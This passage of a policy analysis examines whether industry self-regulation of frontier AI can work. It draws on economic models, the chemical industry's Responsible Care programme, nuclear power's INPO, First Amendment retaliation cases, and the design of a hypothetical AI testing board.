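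Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum objected that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization to answer public concern, and that the Authority might not solve the problem. The objection has some force, because three of the Forum's four founders are now planning a second body to do much of the same work. But the Forum has never tested a model or certified an auditor, so the Authority would add something if it did either.

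Civil-society groups mostly object that the companies would be judging themselves. Toh told the Associated Press that decisions with such large public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing still plays if companies are also told to set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. The companies can limit what those outsiders see or stop using them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts in government to make these decisions. That would answer the complaint about self-regulation, but the government's own centre would first need a permanent director and a much larger budget.

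Developers and their critics could also work through an existing standards committee, INCITS. It is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private organization that oversees most voluntary standard-setting in the United States. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to join a new INCITS project on managing the risks of frontier AI, including cyber and biological threats.

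ANSI requires accredited committees to be open to anyone affected, balance different interests, work by consensus and hear appeals. A group of three laboratories would struggle to meet these conditions. Meta, Cohere or Upturn could join an accredited committee without an invitation from the three. The process is slower, as the experience of Europe's AI standards committee suggests, and an INCITS standard would be as voluntary as one from the Authority. The three companies could still write their tests first and then bring them to the committee, which would give outsiders a chance to object before customers and insurers began to rely on the results.

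## Does government pressure make self-regulation stronger or weaker?

Government pressure usually makes self-regulation stricter when officials can credibly threaten tougher regulation and can check what firms do. Without that threat, an industry's rules tend to attract firms that want a better reputation without doing the work. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, had no penalties, and researchers found no evidence that it reduced pollution. The nuclear industry's programme was backed by a powerful regulator and seems to have worked much better. But most of this research is about governments that wanted more safety, and it offers little evidence about governments that want companies to stop cooperating.

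### Why an industry needs a threat

After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. Every chemical company would have gained from a better collective reputation, but each had an incentive to let the others pay for it.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems. Under adverse selection, the worst performers join a programme to hide among better ones. Under moral hazard, members make less effort after joining. Free riders benefit from the industry's reputation without contributing to it.

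The threat of a strict law gives an industry a reason to regulate itself, since the law would cost every firm money. But the threat doesn't solve free riding, because each firm would still prefer that the others pay for the self-regulation that might prevent the law. So the industry also needs a way to make individual members comply, or a few firms large enough to gain from acting alone.

### A self-regulator that does just enough

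*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulator that polices fraud by its own members. In the model, a broker invests a client's money and the client cannot see the return. The broker can falsely report a poor return and keep the difference. The self-regulator decides how often to investigate reports of poor returns.

A client can keep a broker honest through the threat of punishment or by paying a bonus when the broker reports a good result. When investigations are rare, punishment is unlikely, so the bonus has to be large. A self-regulator that serves its members therefore investigates less often than clients would like, which lets brokers earn more even though they compete with each other.

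If the government can see how often the self-regulator investigates and can add investigations of its own, the self-regulator does best by investigating as often as the government would have done alone. The government then has no reason to step in. Government investigations would cost more, because officials know less about the business, and clients would end up paying for them. Some clients would then take their money elsewhere, which would hurt the brokers too.

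*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numerical values to the model. In one version, an investment has a 25% chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns 20, and an investigation costs the self-regulator 10.

| Threat | Cost of a government investigation | Share of poor results the self-regulator investigates |
|---|---|---|
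| Absent | No government enforcement | 32% |
| Weak | 55 | 54% |
| Strong | 40 | 67% |

With no government, the self-regulator investigates 32% of poor results and its members get a payoff of 17. Under the strong threat, the government would respond to that policy by investigating too, and the members' payoff would fall to 10. If the self-regulator investigates 67% instead, the government stays out and the members get 11, which is the best they can do under that threat. The threat is weaker when government investigations cost 55, because the government would then investigate less often.

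The government investigates nobody in any row of the table, so counting its cases could not distinguish a strong threat from no threat. In the model, the self-regulator also has no reason to be stricter than the government would be. If a new administration wanted fewer investigations, the self-regulator could become less strict too.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 people in a Prague laboratory, who played the self-regulator or the government for ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices the model predicts, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. People playing the government almost always responded sensibly, while those playing the self-regulator took longer to learn because they had to anticipate that response. The players could see the payoffs for both sides, but a real industry may misjudge how far officials would go.

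### Firms that act before there is a law

DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the government already has the power to step in. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) studies firms trying to prevent a new law, which is closer to the position of American AI companies.

They argue that people who want a law must spend money and time to get it. Suppose a law would make factories cut pollution by 100 units, each worth $1 million to the people living nearby, and a campaign for the law would cost those people $60 million. If the factories voluntarily cut 40 units, the law would add only 60 more, worth $60 million, and the campaign would no longer be worth its cost.

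If a campaign cost only $20 million, the factories would have to cut 80 units to prevent it. If it cost more than $100 million, they could prevent it without cutting anything. The easier it is to get a law passed, the stricter the industry's voluntary rule has to be.

The residents lose nothing from this bargain. They would have spent $60 million on the campaign to gain $100 million from the law, leaving them $40 million better off, and the voluntary cut is also worth $40 million to them. However, people who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign, such as those living downstream, get a cut of 40 units instead of 100.

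Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms reduced their releases more where membership had grown. This supports the theory, although places where more people join such groups may differ in other ways that affect pollution.

Voluntary action can also reduce the pressure that produced it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in the *American Political Science Review*, describes experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An AI safety pledge signed by every leading developer might therefore do more to prevent a law than a stricter pledge signed by two of them.

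A self-regulator's investigations can also replace the penalties that clients would otherwise impose by avoiding people with bad reputations, according to a later model in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007). In the model, the self-regulator's members can gain from this while their clients lose.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose how much and where, so it might comply by using less office paper.

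Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than similar firms, as adverse selection would predict.

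After Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. This may be because the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it, or because members reported emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox found no clear effect in either direction when they looked instead at firms that joined or left during the period, so their evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak.

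Firms choose whether to join such a programme, so its effect is hard to separate from differences between the firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using facts about a company's other plants. If political pressure in New Jersey leads a company to join Responsible Care, its plant in Louisiana joins too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The researchers could then compare that plant with similar plants whose owners had not joined.

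A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that joining the programme brought no reduction in pollution for a given number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than if they had not joined. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. The comparison would be less reliable if a company's plants shared improvements in pollution control, which the method assumes they do not.

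The chemical industry still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. This is compatible with Maxwell and colleagues' finding that firms respond to the threat of regulation, because each company could clean up its own plants whatever the association did. But the studies cannot show whether penalties would have made Responsible Care work, since no member faced any. The association did not require outside certification until 2002, after both studies' data end.

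### When firms keep their promises

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kept their promises to police themselves.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises when inspectors were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

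The finding about explicit threats seems to contradict the two models, in which threats make firms behave better. One explanation is that a company facing punishment may sign a promise just to escape it, then do little once officials have moved on. Regular inspections continue after the company signs, so a government that wants companies to change their behavior should probably put less effort into extracting promises and more into checking that companies keep them.

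Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that plants that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinized those plants less. The study found strong evidence of both effects among plants with clean records, but none among plants with worse records. Voluntary promises are therefore less informative when they come from companies with poor records.

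### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other operators, who know where problems are likely to be and what a well-run plant looks like. INPO then scores the plant, and the industry's chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant scores poorly has to face peers who know that a mistake there could lead to the loss of their own plants.

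The operators own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's evaluation scores when setting premiums. Federal law adds to their shared interest in safety by requiring each operator to contribute if an accident at any plant causes damage beyond that plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

The third source of pressure is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine an operator or shut a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank. But King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment. The NRC then carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

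The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO had warned the plant's owner about poor management for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its top executives left. INPO's peer pressure led to serious changes only after the NRC had stopped the owner from selling the plant's power.

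The NRC also gained from the arrangement because INPO's visiting engineers could judge management and training in more detail than most government inspectors could. The insurer got an expert assessment of risk, and INPO got two ways to pressure plants to follow its advice, so all three organizations were more effective than they would have been alone.

Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s, but nobody can say how much of this drop INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator joined INPO, there were no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this lack of non-members as a general reason why programmes in concentrated industries are hard to evaluate.

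INPO and the NRC could also fail together. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Neither body had caught the problem in the years it took to develop.

### Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The best-known measurement covers the commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

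The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study could count only what companies had made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. A company that scored zero may therefore have good security, but outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise. Responsible Care had the same problem when members graded themselves.

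Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish frameworks explaining which risks from their models would be unacceptable and what they would do about them. Twenty companies eventually signed. Ten months after the deadline, twelve had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The result is better than it looks because the twelve included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. However, publishing a framework is much easier than following it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

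Disclosure may also be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, reported that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The Trump administration took office between the two editions and was less interested in regulating AI, so the theory would predict a fall. But the researchers also changed many of their questions and some of the companies they covered, so the scores are weak evidence that a reduced threat of regulation made companies more secretive.

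None of these studies measures the effect of government pressure directly. Measuring it may become easier because some voluntary promises are now legal duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Researchers could compare how well companies keep promises covered by the law with how well they keep those that remain voluntary, such as the ones in the White House accord. The penalty is small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so the law may matter mostly because it gives officials a reason to examine what companies do.

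### Three kinds of pressure

In both models, a company escapes the threat by behaving more safely. But governments can also threaten companies for cooperating at all, or for following a policy that officials dislike. Companies escape those threats in other ways, which affect their self-regulatory body differently.

| What officials want | Easiest way for a company to escape the threat | Likely effect on the shared body | Example |
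|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards | Improve its safeguards | Stronger, if someone checks | INPO |
| Less coordination | Leave the body | Weaker, or closed | Net-zero alliances |
| A different policy | Support the change officials want | Survives but follows officials | The American Bar Association's law-school accreditor |

When officials threaten companies for coordinating, a more credible threat weakens self-regulation. The climate and advertising alliances collapsed under this kind of pressure, and stricter rules would only have given their opponents more to complain about. The studies of chemical plants do not contradict this, because the public was angry at those companies for polluting, not for belonging to an association.

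DeMarzo and colleagues assumed a government that wanted to protect customers, but their model can be extended to governments with other aims. A self-regulator that does just enough to keep officials away will try to satisfy whatever those officials care about. If they want fewer diversity rules or faster AI releases, then by the same reasoning the self-regulator would offer those. It may look successful because the government never steps in, even as its rules become less useful to the public.

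These kinds of pressure can also work against each other. King and Lenox write that the chemical association had so little control over its members partly because of antitrust rules, which often bar competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement. A government that demands strict self-regulation while threatening antitrust cases therefore makes it legally risky for an industry to enforce its own rules. American AI companies are in roughly this position, because the White House has asked them to agree on safety standards without giving them antitrust immunity.

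Congress could also accidentally weaken the kind of threat that encourages self-regulation. By limiting state safety laws, the proposed FRONTIER Act would make stricter laws harder to pass. By Maxwell and colleagues' reasoning, companies would then need to do less voluntarily to prevent them.

### How much applies to AI companies?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some ways. A few companies build the most capable models, each would suffer if another caused a disaster, and their engineers understand the technology better than most officials do. Because the Frontier Model Forum has six members, compared with the chemical association's 180, it could also more easily notice a company that was not contributing. A very large developer might gain enough from the industry's good reputation to pay for safety work that helps its competitors.

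Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in their own regions at prices set by regulators, so an operator could share a better way to maintain a pump without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and sometimes gain an advantage by releasing a model a few weeks earlier. They have much more to lose from telling each other how their models work, or from accepting a reviewer's advice to wait.

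AI self-regulatory bodies also lack the kind of regulator and insurer that support INPO. The United States has no permanent AI regulator that can inspect a laboratory and stop its work, as the NRC can with a nuclear plant. An export control order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models may frighten companies without specifying which safeguards would prevent another. The AI industry has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, and developers are not required to pay for one another's accidents.

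AI safety is also harder to measure than safety in the chemical or nuclear industries. Researchers could test whether Responsible Care worked because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic releases every year. Nuclear operators could count emergency shutdowns. AI companies have no comparable figure that shows whether one laboratory is safer than another, and a test that is useful for this year's models may be too easy for next year's. If a government threatened to regulate unless AI became safer, the government and the industry would have no agreed way to tell whether it had.

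The findings about checking therefore apply to AI better than the findings about threats. Chemical companies that graded themselves did not clean up faster than others, and plants with poor records were less likely to keep their promises. There is little reason to expect AI companies to do better under the same conditions, especially when they are competing harder. A strong threat is much less certain to produce an AI version of INPO, because INPO depended on a regulator, an insurer and a lack of competition as well as on fear of another accident.

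## What can protect a self-regulatory body's independence?

In the United States, a self-regulatory body can get some protection from the First Amendment and some from how its founders or Congress design it. Courts have stopped officials from using investigations and licence reviews to punish speech. They are much less likely to help a body that faces a genuine legal question, loses an informal role in policymaking or has a delegated power taken away. Good design can protect a body in some of these cases, but most of the options also make it harder for the public to correct a body that is doing its job badly.

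### Persuasion and coercion

In 1956, Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. It sent wholesalers lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops, and a police officer usually came by to ask what it had done in response.

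In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected Rhode Island's argument that the commission only gave advice because it could not fine or prosecute anyone. The Court reasoned that people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It also let four publishers sue, although the commission had written only to distributors. A distributor has little reason to go to court because it loses little by dropping a few titles, while the publisher may lose its whole investment in a book.

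A self-regulatory body is in much the same position as those publishers. If officials quietly urge a company to leave an AI standards body, the company can leave without losing much, and the body suffers most of the harm.

In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied *Bantam Books* to a regulator's pressure on an organization's business partners. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator and was investigating insurance that the NRA, a gun-rights group, offered its members. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters encouraging banks and insurers to review their relationships with the NRA.

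The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. Some of the insurance was illegal, but that did not entitle Vullo to use her enforcement powers to punish the NRA's advocacy. She remained free to criticize the NRA and pursue the violations the insurers had admitted, according to a passage quoted by Deseret News (2024).

Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists four factors that help separate persuasion from coercion: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. If a Commerce Department official told a developer that the Frontier Model Forum is alarmist and that serious companies should leave it, that would probably be persuasion. If the official added that companies outside the Forum get export licences faster, the Forum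 could have a good claim, even if the official never contacted it.

A self-regulatory body that wins on the First Amendment principle may still receive no damages. An encyclopedia entry, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, records that the appeals court dismissed the case in 2025 because Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Federal officials have even more protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that they cannot be sued for damages over First Amendment retaliation. An AI body would therefore usually have to ask a court to order officials to stop.

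### When an investigation is retaliation

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X were appearing next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC, which was investigating advertising boycotts, demanded 20 categories of information from Media Matters, including its budgets, editorial methods and communications with other groups that rate websites.

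A company that receives such a demand must normally wait for the FTC to ask a court to enforce it before challenging it. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked this demand before the FTC had gone to court, on August 15, 2025. On October 23, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to keep her order in place while the FTC appealed. The majority in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) explained that Media Matters did not have to wait because the demand was already suppressing its speech. Other groups had stopped communicating with it, and its staff had held back from reporting on the FTC's conditions for the Omnicom merger.

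To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that the First Amendment protected its conduct, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. The FTC contested only the last point. The majority relied on several facts about the FTC's motives:

- While seeking to become FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts.
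- He had hired three senior staff who had publicly attacked Media Matters.
- Courts had already blocked similar demands from Texas and Missouri as probable retaliation.
- The FTC's demand did not name the suspected violation, as the law requires. The FTC added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

Judge Justin Walker dissented, pointing out that the FTC had sent 17 demands in the same investigation and that the record contained no statement about Media Matters by an FTC decision-maker before it began. The number of demands is a good argument, because an agency that questions a whole field is less likely to be pursuing a grudge against one member, though it would be less persuasive if officials had chosen the field for its opinions. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown its other demands were as broad, but it called the facts "presumably unique" and warned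 that Media Matters would find it hard to win at trial.

That October order is the latest appellate ruling in the case, and no appeals court ever decided whether the FTC had broken the law. Judges heard the FTC's appeal on April 13, 2026, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand. It said it no longer needed the material because it had settled with three advertising agencies, as MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026) reported. Media Matters accused it of trying to avoid defeat, according to MediaPost's *FTC Wants To Withdraw Appeal Against Media Matters*. The case ended on May 4, when Media Matters (2026) announced that the FTC had promised never to send it a substantially similar demand.

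The FTC also dropped its demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, but by then NewsGuard had handed over more than 41,000 pages (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025, *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair*). The FTC's orders against the advertising agencies, potential customers for such ratings, remain in force. NewsGuard is asking the courts to block the condition on Omnicom. In October, an appeals panel questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how the company had been harmed (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The panel had apparently not ruled by early December. If NewsGuard wins, an AI standards body could more easily challenge a settlement that barred its members from using its tests.

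A judge has since applied similar reasoning to licences. On November 25, 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from reviewing ABC's broadcast licences early, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). She counted eleven times in two years that President Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions. The FCC argued that she could not intervene before it had refused a renewal, but she answered that an early review could itself frighten a broadcaster into silence. Her ruling is preliminary, but a licensed AI assessor could use the same argument if officials reviewed its licence early after a critical report.

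Ferguson and Trump had both spoken openly about their targets. If an official disliked an AI body's work but never said so, the body's lawyers would have much less evidence of motive.

### Where the First Amendment stops helping

The First Amendment does not protect a body from sincere law enforcement. According to Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, the Court said in *Bantam Books* that officials could still hold private discussions that were genuinely meant to help a distributor obey the law. Even an agency with a retaliatory motive can win if it shows that it would have acted anyway. An antitrust agency could plausibly show this if AI companies had agreed on a common release threshold, because the law on such agreements is unclear. The companies also could not defend the agreement itself as speech, an argument that failed in 1990 when it was made by trial lawyers who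 had refused to represent poor defendants.

A body also has little protection when officials refuse it a discretionary benefit. The government may not cancel a grant to punish speech, but it has wide freedom to choose whose advice it takes. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which public colleges discussed policy only with representatives chosen by the faculty union. Other instructors objected, but the Court held that the Constitution gives nobody a right to make officials listen. The Forum therefore could not have won a place in the White House accord by suing.

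Finally, a private body has no right to keep powers that the government delegated to it. Congress could end FINRA's role and have a government agency regulate brokers directly without violating anyone's freedom of speech. FINRA could still publish its opinions, but brokers could ignore them. The accounting board would probably be worse off, because courts treat it as part of the government and it may have no First Amendment rights.

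### Comparing the design choices

A body's founders can prepare for some of the pressures that courts won't stop. The table shows which of the three levers (legal status, official approval and representative role) each design choice makes harder to use.

| Design choice | Resists | Does little about | Cost to accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and deadlines in statute | Approval | Legal status, representative role | Officials may have to accept a weak rule |
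| Written reasons and appeal | Approval | Representative role | Companies can use appeals to delay rules |
| Fixed terms and limits on removal | Approval of the body; control of its leaders | Antitrust liability | A poor leader stays longer |
| Several funders or a levy | Legal status, by helping the body survive a lawsuit | Approval | Dissatisfied payers cannot stop paying a levy |
| Majority of outside directors | Legal status, in part | Approval, representative role | Directors may answer to nobody |
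| Right to publish findings | Representative role | Antitrust liability | Nobody can stop a mistaken report |
| Recognition in several countries | Approval, in part | Legal status | The body can favour the most lenient government |
| Automatic expiry of powers | None directly | All three | None; it increases accountability |

**Criteria and deadlines** work best if the law says what happens when officials miss a deadline. If the SEC misses its deadline for deciding on a rule FINRA has proposed, the rule counts as approved. A body that relied on a state government for antitrust immunity could not safely use the same approach, because under *Ticor* a state's silence does not count as the supervision that immunity requires. It would be better off with a right to ask a court to order officials to decide. Legislators can also make criteria hard to amend, as Britain did with its Royal Charter on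 the press, but officials can still remove the benefits of meeting them.

A duty to give **written reasons** can help even when officials ignore it. In the Media Matters case, the lack of an explanation counted against the FTC. The drawback is that opponents of a safety rule can also go to court, as opponents of Nasdaq's board diversity rule did.

**Fixed terms** can protect leaders and licences. ABC's licences usually last eight years, so the early reviews stood out. Congress could recognize an AI body for five years and allow an earlier review only for listed reasons, such as fraud. Congress can do less to protect the agency officials who supervise the body, because the president can now remove FTC commissioners at will.

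**Funding** matters most when a body needs lawyers, as the advertising alliance GARM did. A levy is steadier than membership fees because companies cannot avoid it by leaving. But whoever approves the levy gains influence over the body, as the SEC has over the accounting board.

**Outside directors** make it harder to argue that competitors are running the body for their own benefit. They do not remove the antitrust risk, because the members may still be agreeing to restrict what they sell. A board of professors and retired officials may also find it harder to speak for the industry, which gives the government a reason to consult someone else. If government officials choose the outside directors, the appointments can give them another way to control the body.

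**A right to publish** lets a body influence customers and journalists after officials stop inviting it to meetings. The First Amendment also protects what the body publishes. An AI body would need one limit on this right, because a report explaining a jailbreak could help criminals use it. A short, fixed delay before publication would give the developer time to fix the problem without letting anyone block the report.

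**Recognition abroad** would let a body keep some official standing if the US government withdrew its recognition, but it offers little protection from American investigators. The FTC demanded 29 categories of documents from the Global Disinformation Index, which is based in London, though it later withdrew the demand. Moving entirely abroad could leave a body worse off, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American body that added recognition in Britain or the EU would keep those rights.

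**Automatic expiry** mainly protects the public from the body, and from a government that has taken control of it. Expiry makes the body more dependent on Congress, which can demand changes each time it renews the body's powers. It therefore makes more sense for a power to inspect laboratories or impose fines than for basic legal protection for sharing information about threats.

### A hypothetical body under pressure

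A hypothetical private nonprofit called the Model Testing Board has six AI developers as members, and Congress has let it propose binding rules on testing models before release. A federal agency must approve or reject each proposal within 90 days, using criteria in the statute, and must explain its decision. Five of the nine directors come from outside the industry. The directors choose their own chair for a fixed term, and the board may publish its findings without asking permission.

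**The agency refuses a rule.** Suppose the Board proposes 30 days of outside testing for any model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. If the agency rejects the rule only because it does not fit "the administration's priorities", the Board can argue in court that this is not one of the statutory criteria. A judge would probably send the decision back to the agency, but that could take a year, and by then developers would have released the models that prompted the rule.

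If the agency shows evidence that the delay would leave hospitals and banks without better defensive tools, the Board will probably lose. Congress could not safely prevent this by limiting the agency to technical objections, since the Fifth Circuit struck down the original horseracing law over a similar limit. The Board's most useful protection would then be its right to publish the test as voluntary guidance. Developers could adopt it at once, and customers could ask the others why they had not.

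Letting a self-regulatory body's directors choose its chair can help protect its independence. Suppose the chair tells a newspaper that the government's own testing is inadequate, and officials want to replace her. They cannot dismiss her, because the directors choose the chair. If the agency had appointed her, it could probably have replaced her. Even if the law had limited its power to remove her, a court might have struck down that limit.

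Officials can still put pressure on the members. If they say they have lost confidence in her, that is persuasion, and the directors may decide that she has become a liability. If they warn that developers will wait longer for export licences while she stays, that would be much closer to what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. The member companies might prefer to give in, but their four directors cannot outvote the five outsiders. Because her term is fixed, the directors would also have to remove her openly and could not just decline to renew her contract a few months later.

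These protections would equally protect a chair who deserved to be removed, so the bylaws should let the directors remove her for misconduct or serious neglect, after giving reasons.

**An antitrust agency investigates.** It asks the Board and its members for every message about the testing rule. If the agency names the suspected violation, requests similar documents from all six developers and is acting on a customer's complaint, a retaliation claim would probably fail. The Board could defend itself better with minutes showing that members discussed test methods but never release dates.

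Suppose instead that the agency demands drafts of a critical report a week after it appears, and that an official had already promised to "deal with" the Board. The Board's lawyers could then ask a court to block the demand before the agency tried to enforce it, as Media Matters did. The Supreme Court may have made such challenges easier in a 2026 ruling for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, although this is Media Matters' own reading of the ruling (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

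Either investigation could bankrupt the Board before a judge ruled. Suppose the Board has six members and spends $24 million a year. Each member pays $4 million if equal fees fund the whole budget, or $2 million if a levy on sales of frontier models funds half. An investigation then adds $5 million in legal costs and leads two members to leave.

| | Fees only | Half fees, half levy |
|---|---|---|
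| Fees lost when two members leave | $8 million | $4 million |
| Legal costs | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total shortfall | $13 million | $9 million |
| Share of the annual budget | 54% | 38% |

The levy only reduces the damage, so the Board would also need savings. A $9 million reserve would sustain the Board for a year under the second design but would fall $4 million short under the first. METR, an outside evaluator that the FTC reportedly plans to question, may also need a reserve.
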